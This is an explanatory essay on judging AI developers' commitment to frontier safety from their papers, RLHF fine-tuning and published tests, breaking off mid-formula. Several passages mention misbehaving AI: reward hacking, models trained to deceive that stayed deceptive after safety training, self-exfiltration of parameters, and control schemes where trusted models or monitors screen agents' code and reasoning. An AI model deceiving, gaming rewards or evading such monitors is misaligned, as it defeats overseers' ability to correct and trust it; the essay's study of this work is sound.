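# How to judge an AI developer's commitment to frontier safety from its papers, fine-tuning and tests

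## What the assessment asks and what can count as evidence

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek build general-purpose models that can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable of these are called frontier models. Frontier safety is the work of reducing the severe risks they may pose, chiefly large-scale misuse (such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack) and loss of human control over the models. Most large developers say they do this work, but hardly anyone outside can inspect it. Outsiders therefore infer a developer's commitment from its research papers, its account of how it trains its models, the tests it publishes, and how it acts when safety conflicts with its other goals.

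In October 2023 Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported that some Chinese laboratories had publicised safety measures for their language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluations they said they had run mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content rather than more dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear whether the laboratories were investing in frontier safety.

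A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further to shape how it behaves. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

Evaluations are tests of the model. A content-safety test looks for toxic, false, biased or legally forbidden output. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives examples of such capabilities, including designing biological or cyber weapons and a model copying its own parameters onto a new server. A model that produces no toxic output may still be good at breaking into a bank's network,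 so a clean result on toxicity doesn't show whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

Developers also publish system cards and safety frameworks. A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the developer will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, including by fine-tuning away the model's refusals.

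By these definitions, the 2023 finding looks modest. Some laboratories had steered their models towards answers that people liked and had checked the output for falsehood and abuse. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to do both. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, but its largest benefit to a company is a model that responds to what users want and helps them. It also helps the company avoid embarrassing incidents and output that regulators may prohibit. A developer with no interest in severe risks would still use it. However, Concordia AI could see only what the laboratories had stated in public, and the laboratories may have run other tests without disclosing them.

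Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) later examined three more developers but did not settle the question. Shanghai AI Lab said that a new variant of RLHF reduced reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure), but did not explain how it had measured the reduction. Zhipu AI described its use of RLHF and treated safety as the avoidance of harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek said its ultimate aim was alignment with human values and reported no safety benchmark for DeepSeek-V2.

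The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found a published safety result for 31 of them, and for nine at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. It also used a strict counting rule. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A developer that tests its flagship and then releases ten small variants therefore scores badly. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies' safety by the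 share of their models with published results.

### Commitment and the things it resembles

Commitment to frontier safety means devoting scarce resources (people, compute, time, revenue) to it over time, beyond what customers or regulators already require. Scholars of international relations use the word for a pledge to do or not do something. A pledge can be evidence of commitment in the resource sense, but a developer can make one without devoting any resources to the work.

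The phrase "beyond what customers or regulators already require" rules out a lot of evidence. Chinese companies must take their public generative-AI services through a filing and registration process which, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China*, tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A national standard from the same year tells developers to sample at least 4,000 items from their training data and reach 96% compliance. A Chinese developer that reports content-safety tests may therefore only be obeying the rules. Regulation also weakens the evidence from Western safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, sometimes without quantitative thresholds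 or genuinely independent audits. A framework that a developer wrote years before any deadline is better evidence than one it wrote to meet the deadline.

A model's safe behaviour does not show that its developer is committed to safety. The model may be too weak to do severe harm, or it may behave well because customers like that. A committed developer can also release a model that fails in a way nobody thought to test.

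Technical skill is also a poor measure of a company's commitment to safety. When Concordia AI identified eleven leading Chinese groups in frontier safety research, it gauged their quality by conference awards and citation rankings, and eight had a senior author with at least one such honour. Those honours are a reasonable guide to who can do good research, but they don't show how much of a company's staff and computing power goes to safety. Most of the eleven groups are also at universities rather than companies.

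Openness is the hardest factor to account for, because nearly all the evidence reaches outsiders through publication, and a developer may have good reasons to keep safety work private. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it, and that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a company a reason to hide it from competitors. Governments also interfere with publication. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. The episode doesn't suggest that Z.ai had become less committed to safety.

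AI companies are disclosing less overall. Fudan University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40. This drop does not measure a decline in safety work, because a company that stops describing its training data may still be spending as much on safety as before. Disclosing less is a separate fault that makes the spending harder to check.

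### When an indicator carries information

An indicator is an observable fact about a developer that someone takes as evidence of commitment. Almost anything can serve. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts every visible output or action of a company as a candidate, including what it leaves unsaid and undone. What makes one indicator better than another is how much more often it turns up among committed developers than among uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

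$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{committed})}{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{not committed})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the indicator is worthless as evidence, however admirable the activity behind it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when the probability is written as odds (the chance that the developer is committed divided by the chance that it is not):

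$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor starts out believing that one in four developers of a certain kind is committed, which gives odds of 1 to 3. The assessor then learns that one such developer uses RLHF, as do 98% of committed developers and 95% of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so the probability of commitment rises from 25% to just under 26%. If the assessor learns instead that the developer published an unflattering dangerous-capability result before launch, as 60% of committed developers and 10% of uncommitted ones would, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%.

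Silence is also evidence, though its weight varies. In the same example, a developer that publishes no such result has a ratio of 40/90, and the probability drops to 13%. Suppose instead that the developer is in a country whose government discourages publication, so that only 15% of committed developers and 5% of uncommitted ones would publish. The ratio for silence is then 85/95, and the probability drops only to 23%. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases it covered. How heavily that counts against the companies depends on how often a committed developer in China would publish, and nobody has a good figure for that.

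The formula is useful even though commitment comes in degrees and assessors rarely have frequencies to put into it, because using it forces them to consider what an uncommitted developer would have done. Such a developer would also have used RLHF, so the first half of the 2023 finding is almost no evidence of commitment.

### Why costly acts are better evidence

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western experts agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous replication and help with weapons. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity. *AI Safety in China #13*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, noted that neither man had previously voiced major concern about frontier risks, so the signatures were news. But the statement did not bind either company, and an executive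 who thought the risks were overblown could have signed it for the good publicity.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them. It distinguishes four ways in which the price can arise:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
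- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as when someone builds large test facilities.
- Installment costs come due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs also come first, but the sender may recover them over time, as with investment in more interpretable models.

An action is stronger evidence of commitment when it requires a sacrifice, because fewer uncommitted developers will take it, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) works out the condition for states, and it carries over to companies fairly well. A promise reassures only if even a badly intentioned actor would lose more by breaking it than it stands to gain. Otherwise that actor can make the promise, wait until it is in a strong position, and break it. For a developer racing for a very large market, a few days of bad press may be far too small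 a penalty. For example, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance with the voluntary promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul was patchy across the world, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

The assessment considers what safety work costs a developer after subtracting its benefits to the developer. RLHF takes a great deal of paid human labour, but it pays for itself by improving the product, so even a developer with no commitment to safety would fund it. Interpretability research, which tries to understand a model's internal workings, is somewhat stronger evidence of commitment, though it too may help engineers design more useful models later.

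An expensive act is also poor evidence if nobody can confirm it happened. In December 2023, a senior vice-president of Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics. That would be a serious expense if true. Concordia AI could not verify the claim, but it noted that Ant employees led the writing of an international standard on security testing for language models, which lends the claim some support. Even if the figure is right, "ethics" may cover a lot of work unrelated to severe risks.

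An assessor should limit how far they insist on costly signals. Rosenstock warns that such signals may be incompatible with competitive success, in which case even committed developers will not send them and their absence proves little. She also warns that once companies know which signals earn credit, they can learn to send them without the conduct they are supposed to indicate. Patell and Guest point out that the standard theory treats the sender's intentions as fixed, whereas real decision-makers change their minds or are replaced. A costly act by a company's former leadership is therefore weak evidence about its present leadership, which is a reason to look for spending that lasts.

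### Who needs the answer, and how to reach it

Funders of safety research can use such an assessment to avoid duplicating work that companies will do anyway, which Delaney and colleagues argue may waste money. Regulators want to know which safeguards would disappear if no rule required them. A job seeker may want to know whether a safety team will get the computing power it needs. Customers care more about the safety of the current model. For them, commitment is mainly a guide to how the developer will treat the next one. A good reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and talent, so developers have good reason to look committed.

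Negotiators have to judge whether whole countries are committed to AI safety. The United States and China plan to open an AI safety dialogue in November 2026, amid a dispute over whether China takes the subject seriously. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues that China does take it seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. A negotiator would misjudge what China could deliver by assuming that every Chinese developer that is silent about safety is indifferent to it, or that every developer that signs a safety commitment has a plan to meet it.

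An assessor can sensibly start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and work towards the evidence that is hardest to fake. The first step is to count and classify the developer's safety papers. The next is to examine its fine-tuning, both what the training objective rewards and what the developer discloses about the process, and then the evaluations it publishes. The assessor can then check those evaluations against outsiders' tests, and the developer's stated intentions against its record of keeping or breaking promises. It is worth combining the indicators into a judgement, or comparing the result with a published grade such as those in the AI Safety Index, only after these steps. Comparisons between countries should come last because the assessor must first work out what a committed developer would have been free to show under each government.

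## Counting and classifying a developer's safety papers

A developer's research papers are the easiest evidence to collect, because anyone can download them. They are also useful evidence, because a paper takes skilled people months to write, and a list of papers shows which problems a company paid its researchers to work on and let them discuss publicly. But an assessor has to make several choices to turn the list into a number, and researchers who chose differently have reached quite different conclusions about the same companies.

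Three counts cover the leading American developers. Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared those three companies, plus Meta and Microsoft, with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger used a language model to pick out the safety work from the titles on the publication pages of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

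### Making a count

The first step is to define safety research, because the definition determines most of the result. Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks, which is close to frontier safety. They left out research on protecting models from theft and on reducing the risks of systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues wanted to cover the whole life of a product, so their "safety and reliability" includes bias, privacy and policy. Their testing category includes performance benchmarks, and their alignment category includes work to make models functional and helpful. An assessor interested in severe risks needs the narrower definition used by Delaney and colleagues.

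It helps to decide how to classify borderline cases before reading any papers. The research sheet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse. It excludes capability research, papers on hallucination (a model's confident false statements) and model cards.

The next step is to choose the corpus, the body of documents to search. Delaney and colleagues went through the companies' websites by hand and also searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title. Strauss and colleagues began with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but found that it held no papers from Anthropic. Anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that Anthropic publishes nothing. To fill the gap, they scraped Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not Meta's. Searching by title also misses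 papers. "Melting Pot", a DeepMind test suite for cooperation among several AI agents, is relevant to safety, but no safety keyword would match its title.

The next step is to decide which developer, if any, gets credit for each paper. A paper might have ten authors, two of them at OpenAI, and a first author at a university. Delaney and colleagues would count it for OpenAI only if it appeared on OpenAI's website, since they otherwise went by the first author. Strauss and colleagues would add one paper to OpenAI's raw total and 0.2 to an adjusted total that divides each paper among its authors. The blogger would count it in full if it appeared on OpenAI's own page. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, so the first-author rule is a fair guide to who spent time on a paper. Counting any author overstates the contribution of a company that has a single author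 on each of many collaborations.

Anyone counting papers must also decide how to treat mergers. Google had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until they merged in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers from before the merger, whereas Strauss and colleagues counted all of Google together with DeepMind.

Sorting papers into research areas takes judgement, and a title alone provides little information. "Putting up Bumpers", for example, is an Anthropic researcher's essay on alignment. Delaney and colleagues read each title and abstract and chose the single area that fitted best. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking", which removed about half of the papers. They then used a language model, which discarded roughly two-thirds of the remaining papers and sorted the rest into eight areas.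 They name three OpenAI models for this work in different places, so repeating it exactly would be hard.

The denominator is the choice most likely to mislead. Delaney and colleagues divided each area by the total number of safety papers, which shows what kind of safety research a company publishes but not how much of its effort goes to safety. Dividing by all of the company's papers looks like the answer, but companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes $S$ safety projects and $C$ capability projects, and publishes a fraction $s$ of the first and $c$ of the second. Then

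$$\text{published safety share} = \frac{sS}{sS + cC}$$

A hypothetical company that completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects devotes a tenth of its effort to safety. If it publishes 60% of the safety work and 10% of the capability work, outsiders see 60 safety papers out of 150, or 40%. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes half as much capability work, the safety share rises to 57%, even though the company has done no more safety research.

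Finally, a second coder should sort at least a sample of the papers without seeing the first coder's answers. Raw agreement is a poor check because most papers obviously have nothing to do with safety. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two coders each mark 15 papers out of 100 as safety research and give the same answer on 90. Chance alone would give about 74.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.61. Of the 20 papers that at least one coder marked, they agreed on 10.

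Delaney and colleagues used a language model as a second coder and changed some of their classifications after seeing its answers. There is less reason to trust language models that classify papers alone. Strauss and colleagues asked two models what share of testing papers dealt substantively with AI systems already in use, and the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and one classified most of these as pre-deployment when the researchers pressed it.

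### What the counts found

A mistake in their code first led Delaney and colleagues to report 61 papers. The corrected total is 80.

| Area | What the research tries to do | First version | Corrected | Share of all 80 | Share of the 49 outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 21 | 31 | 39% | – |
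| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 17 | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire power | 3 | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Honesty | Make models report what they "believe" accurately | 2 | 3 | 4% | 6% |
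| Safety by design | Find fundamentally safer ways to build AI | 2 | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Model organisms | Build small misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

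The correction increased the number of human-feedback papers by half and showed that unlearning, which had seemed to have no papers, had at least one. In a count of this size, a single coding mistake may be the only reason an area appears to have none.

The last column excludes human feedback, the area with the most obvious commercial value. Without those 31 papers, 49 remain, and interpretability's share rises from 24% to 39%. The companies' published research then looks more like an attempt to understand the models and less like product development.

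Removing the whole area goes too far, however, because it also contains work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge well. One approach, debate, has two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues consider debate too undeveloped to help current products, so a company that funds it is giving something up. If 15 of the 31 papers were of this kind (an invented figure), removing only the other 16 would leave 64 papers, 30% of them on interpretability. A fair count requires reading the 31 papers and dividing them.

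Pooling the companies also hides large differences between them. In the first version of the count, which covered two and a half years, Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had written five. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the field's prominence may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to what companies in general want. Someone assessing OpenAI would learn little from the pooled 39%.

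Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI. Corporate researchers contributed to 383 of them. The sums in the study's table show that its "all generative AI" row leaves out the safety papers. With those included, the companies' total is 2,540 papers, of which 15% are on safety, compared with 12% for universities. By this measure the companies look slightly more devoted to safety than the universities, but the study defines safety work broadly and the companies choose which capability work to publish.

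Strauss and colleagues were worried to find that corporate research was concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and failings of deployed AI, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A reader who cares mainly about severe risks could welcome the shift towards alignment. The papers have to be read to judge either view, because "alignment" in this study covers research on preventing deception by AI systems as well as research on making a chatbot more helpful.

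The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model gave each title a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The blogger concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation for safety mostly to its output around 2023.

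That conclusion is too strong for the data. Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate site, which the blogger did not include. Its main site also carries more about products than it used to, as the blogger acknowledges, which lowers the safety share even if the safety work is unchanged. Google DeepMind's page, by contrast, is a full index of its papers, including many scientific ones unrelated to language models. OpenAI's 59 posts in ten years average about six a year, so misreading one or two titles can change the shape of its curve.

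Much of the disagreement between the three studies therefore comes from what they counted and what total they divided it by. Delaney and colleagues can show which kinds of safety research the companies chose, and Strauss and colleagues can compare companies with universities under a broad definition. The blogger's curves show how prominent safety is on each company's public pages. None of the three measured how much of a company's staff or computing power went to frontier safety.

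### The record to May 2026

The Index's research sheet is more recent and covers more companies. It is based on a collection, running to July 2025, that Zach Stein-Perlman made for his website AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute extended the collection to 31 May 2026 and added the five companies in the last rows of this table.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
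|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the year-to-year changes are too small to interpret. If papers appear roughly at random around a steady rate, a yearly count of $n$ will typically vary by about $\sqrt{n}$, so a company that averages nine papers will often publish six or twelve. OpenAI's drop from 12 to 9 is well within that range. Anthropic's rise from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025 is harder to explain by chance, because the difference is 13 and random variation would typically be about $\sqrt{7+20}$, or 5.2.

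Anthropic's count thus nearly tripled while the blogger saw its safety share fall. Both can be true because a company can publish more safety research while increasing its other publications even faster, and the missing alignment site widens the gap between the two findings. The higher count is better evidence of commitment than the lower share, because thirteen more papers a year require funding.

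Google DeepMind's annual count fell from 13 to 9, then reached 7 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 17 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are publishing at roughly their 2025 pace or slightly above it. Meta has published irregularly. The change of compilers in mid-2025 could explain some of these shifts, since the new compilers may have searched more thoroughly or used different criteria for what to include.

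Alibaba Cloud is the only Chinese developer in the sheet with any qualifying papers. Chinese universities and state laboratories publish much more, but those papers are little evidence of what the companies spend. DeepSeek has no qualifying papers, though it releases its models' parameters and even intermediate training checkpoints, which outside safety researchers can use. A company that open could probably publish some safety research if it were doing much of it, so secrecy is not a very convincing explanation. DeepSeek could still have a small safety staff who don't write papers.

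Z.ai seems to be in a similar position. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), safety classifiers and other immediate product needs. It also claims to have an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. The staff are a real expense, but most companies with a chatbot would need people to prevent jailbreaks.

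The zeros for xAI and Mistral are consistent with the Index's other findings. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and said Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk. Neither company faces the constraints on publication that a Chinese company might, so an assessor can treat their lack of safety papers as stronger evidence against commitment than a Chinese company's.

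### Areas that were empty in 2024

Two areas had no papers in the corrected count by Delaney and colleagues. One of them, control, has changed the most since then. Control research aims to let developers use a model safely even if it has goals they don't want, for instance by having a weaker, more trusted model screen its code for backdoors.

OpenAI now lists safety oversight and control among the projects of its safety teams. It also monitors its own coding agents: one of its strongest models reads each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning, and raises an alert when an action seems to go against the user's intent or company policy. Google DeepMind's April 2025 technical report on AGI safety proposes basing some deployment decisions on "control cases", structured arguments that the company would catch a misaligned model's bad behaviour. Anthropic offers control as a topic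 in its research fellowship, and all three companies supply mentors on control to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. The companies plainly have people working on control, but the number of control papers they have produced is uncertain because the research sheet doesn't divide its totals by area.

Research on multi-agent safety has not grown in the same way. Strauss and colleagues noted that the companies had published little research on the safety of AI agents by March 2025, despite the boom in agent products. The three companies' mentors at MATS offer topics including control, scalable oversight, model organisms and security, but not multi-agent safety. The count of zero somewhat understates the work in this area, though. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, but its relevant papers fell outside the count for reasons such as the wording of a title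 or a first author from outside the company.

Model organisms had one paper in 2024 and have since become a standard topic in the companies' mentoring programmes. Unlearning already had two papers in the corrected count. Some newer work doesn't fit the old areas. OpenAI now tests whether outsiders could spot problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and reports the results in its system cards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it would move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical methods that it can check against specific tasks. A count that kept the 2024 headings would put the team's old and new work under the same label.

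### Work that never appears as a paper

Any paper count leaves out research that the company kept to itself. Delaney and colleagues give several possible reasons for not publishing besides the danger of helping attackers or competitors. Foreign governments might use the results, which makes some research a matter of national security. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing up something their colleagues already know.

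Legal and political risks discourage some publications more than others. If a company deliberately builds a deceptive model and shows that its safety training fails to correct it, the paper is evidence of a defect. If a product later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the defect. Such a paper may also encourage new regulation or lead to headlines about a company making dangerous AI. These risks affect some of the most useful research on loss of control, so a cautious legal department could leave a committed developer with a short list of published safety papers.

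There is some evidence that Google DeepMind has held work back. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in its generative-AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and cite a *Financial Times* report that it may be publishing less for competitive reasons. But Microsoft and several of the universities also published less, so corporate secrecy can't explain the whole pattern. Google DeepMind's safety papers in the Index's sheet fell only from 13 to 11 over the same two years. The blogger adds that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish, but this comes from personal acquaintances.

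Papers also appear long after a company has committed resources to them. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much smarter than people. The Index's sheet lists 12 OpenAI papers for that year, the company's highest annual total. Someone looking only at publications would have thought OpenAI was expanding its safety research. It makes sense to treat a year's papers as evidence about decisions managers made one or two years earlier.

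A count of a developer's papers also leaves out its funding for outside researchers, unless their papers carry the company's name. OpenAI has pledged $7.5 million to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up for independent alignment research. Google DeepMind runs a safety research fund that, according to the Future of Life Institute, distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. A count by author affiliation would credit most of the resulting papers to universities.

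### Papers that also make models more capable

A paper can be about safety and still describe work that a company would fund to improve its products. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capability research. For example, researchers testing whether a model can do something dangerous often train it further or give it tools, and what they learn may help others build better agents. More honest models would make fewer false statements, which would open up markets such as medicine.

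In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, track general capability. A test of truthfulness, for instance, may favour whichever model knows more facts. A company can then improve its safety score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research, and present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

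An assessor can guard against it by looking at what a paper compares. If the researchers apply a safety method to a model and show that its safety score rises while its general ability stays about the same, the method has probably improved safety. If they compare last year's model with this year's larger one, the paper mostly documents greater capability. Capability-linked benchmarks can still be useful, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects. But that gain would have come anyway, so it is weak evidence that the developer gave anything up for safety.

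Safety research that makes a model less useful is better evidence of a developer's commitment to safety. Work on limiting power-seeking is an example. A model that avoids acquiring resources or pursuing goals too single-mindedly may be worse at long, autonomous tasks, and companies expect to make a lot of their money from those tasks. Three papers on power-seeking could therefore be stronger evidence of commitment than thirty on ordinary RLHF.

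### Influence and size

Counting papers gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one. To correct for this, Strauss and colleagues also counted citations. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, which gave Carnegie Mellon University 878 generative-AI papers and 17,030 citations, and OpenAI 64 papers and 17,709 citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind also had more papers than any of them.

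Citations are also flawed evidence of commitment. The data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total by nearly three-quarters. In that paper, OpenAI used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions, and many people presumably cite it because the method makes models more useful. A high citation total shows that other researchers found the work valuable, but their reasons may be unrelated to severe risks.

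Firm size also affects the comparison. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar totals in the Index's sheet (40 and 46), but Strauss and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with 969 generative-AI papers after adjustment and Anthropic with 62. Anthropic evidently devotes a much larger share of its published research to frontier safety. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different years and one of them counts all of Google.

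The plain total of safety papers is the right measure of how much a company adds to the world's safety research. A measure of commitment should adjust for the company's size, because commitment concerns willingness to give up scarce resources. Five papers from a firm with fifty researchers therefore count for more than five from a firm with two thousand. The best denominator would be the number of research staff or the computing power available to them, but companies seldom publish either in a form that outsiders can compare. A company's total number of papers on all topics is a poor substitute because it leaves out unpublished research.

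### Using incentives where papers are missing

Delaney and colleagues tried to account for unpublished work by examining companies' incentives to pursue each research area. They considered the company's reputation, the regulations it faces or expects, and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback scores well on all three. Robustness also scores well, because customers in high-stakes fields need systems that don't fail on unusual inputs. Model organisms research scores badly because it brings little good publicity, creates legal risks and hardly improves the product.

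Considering incentives and secrecy helps an assessor interpret a gap in published research. Companies have strong incentives to work on robustness, but their researchers have an obvious reason not to publish, because attackers would read the papers, so a count of ten papers probably understates the work done. Companies have weaker incentives to study power-seeking and less need to keep that research secret, so a shortage of papers more likely reflects a shortage of research. The method can't measure how much work is unpublished, and it relies on the analysts' judgement of what companies want.

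For judging commitment, the incentives are most useful for estimating what an uncommitted developer would do. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of a company's staff and leaders out of their analysis, so it predicts how a company would behave if it cared only about its reputation, legal position and products. Such a company would publish plenty on human feedback, so those papers have a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would rarely publish a model-organism study showing that its own safety techniques fail, so the one that Anthropic researchers published in 2024 is much stronger evidence of commitment. In that study, models they had trained to deceive mostly remained deceptive after safety training.

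Developers' incentives also change, and when they do, we have to weigh the evidence again. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no regulation that called for control research, and they thought its main commercial benefit was letting companies deploy models they couldn't fully trust. That benefit has grown now that companies let AI agents work on their own code. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents may protect the public, but it also protects OpenAI from agents that break its security rules. A control paper from a purely commercial developer would have been surprising in 2023, but by 2026 such a developer has good reasons of its own to write one.

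## What a fine-tuning objective rewards, and why RLHF alone says little

A developer's papers show what its researchers study, while fine-tuning shapes the model that customers use. Many developers say that they use RLHF and describe it as a safety measure. How much this tells an outsider about their commitment to safety depends on the training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to increase. An RLHF objective can reward answers that please users, answers that avoid harm, or a mixture, and developers call all of these RLHF.

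### Turning people's choices into a score

Modern RLHF dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers wanted to train systems on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. For example, a clean table is hard to define in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may satisfy it while leaving the table dirty. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

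Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, its large language model at the time, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
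2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give answers that score highly.

The reward model learns from pairs, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices that people made. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers to it, and $R(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

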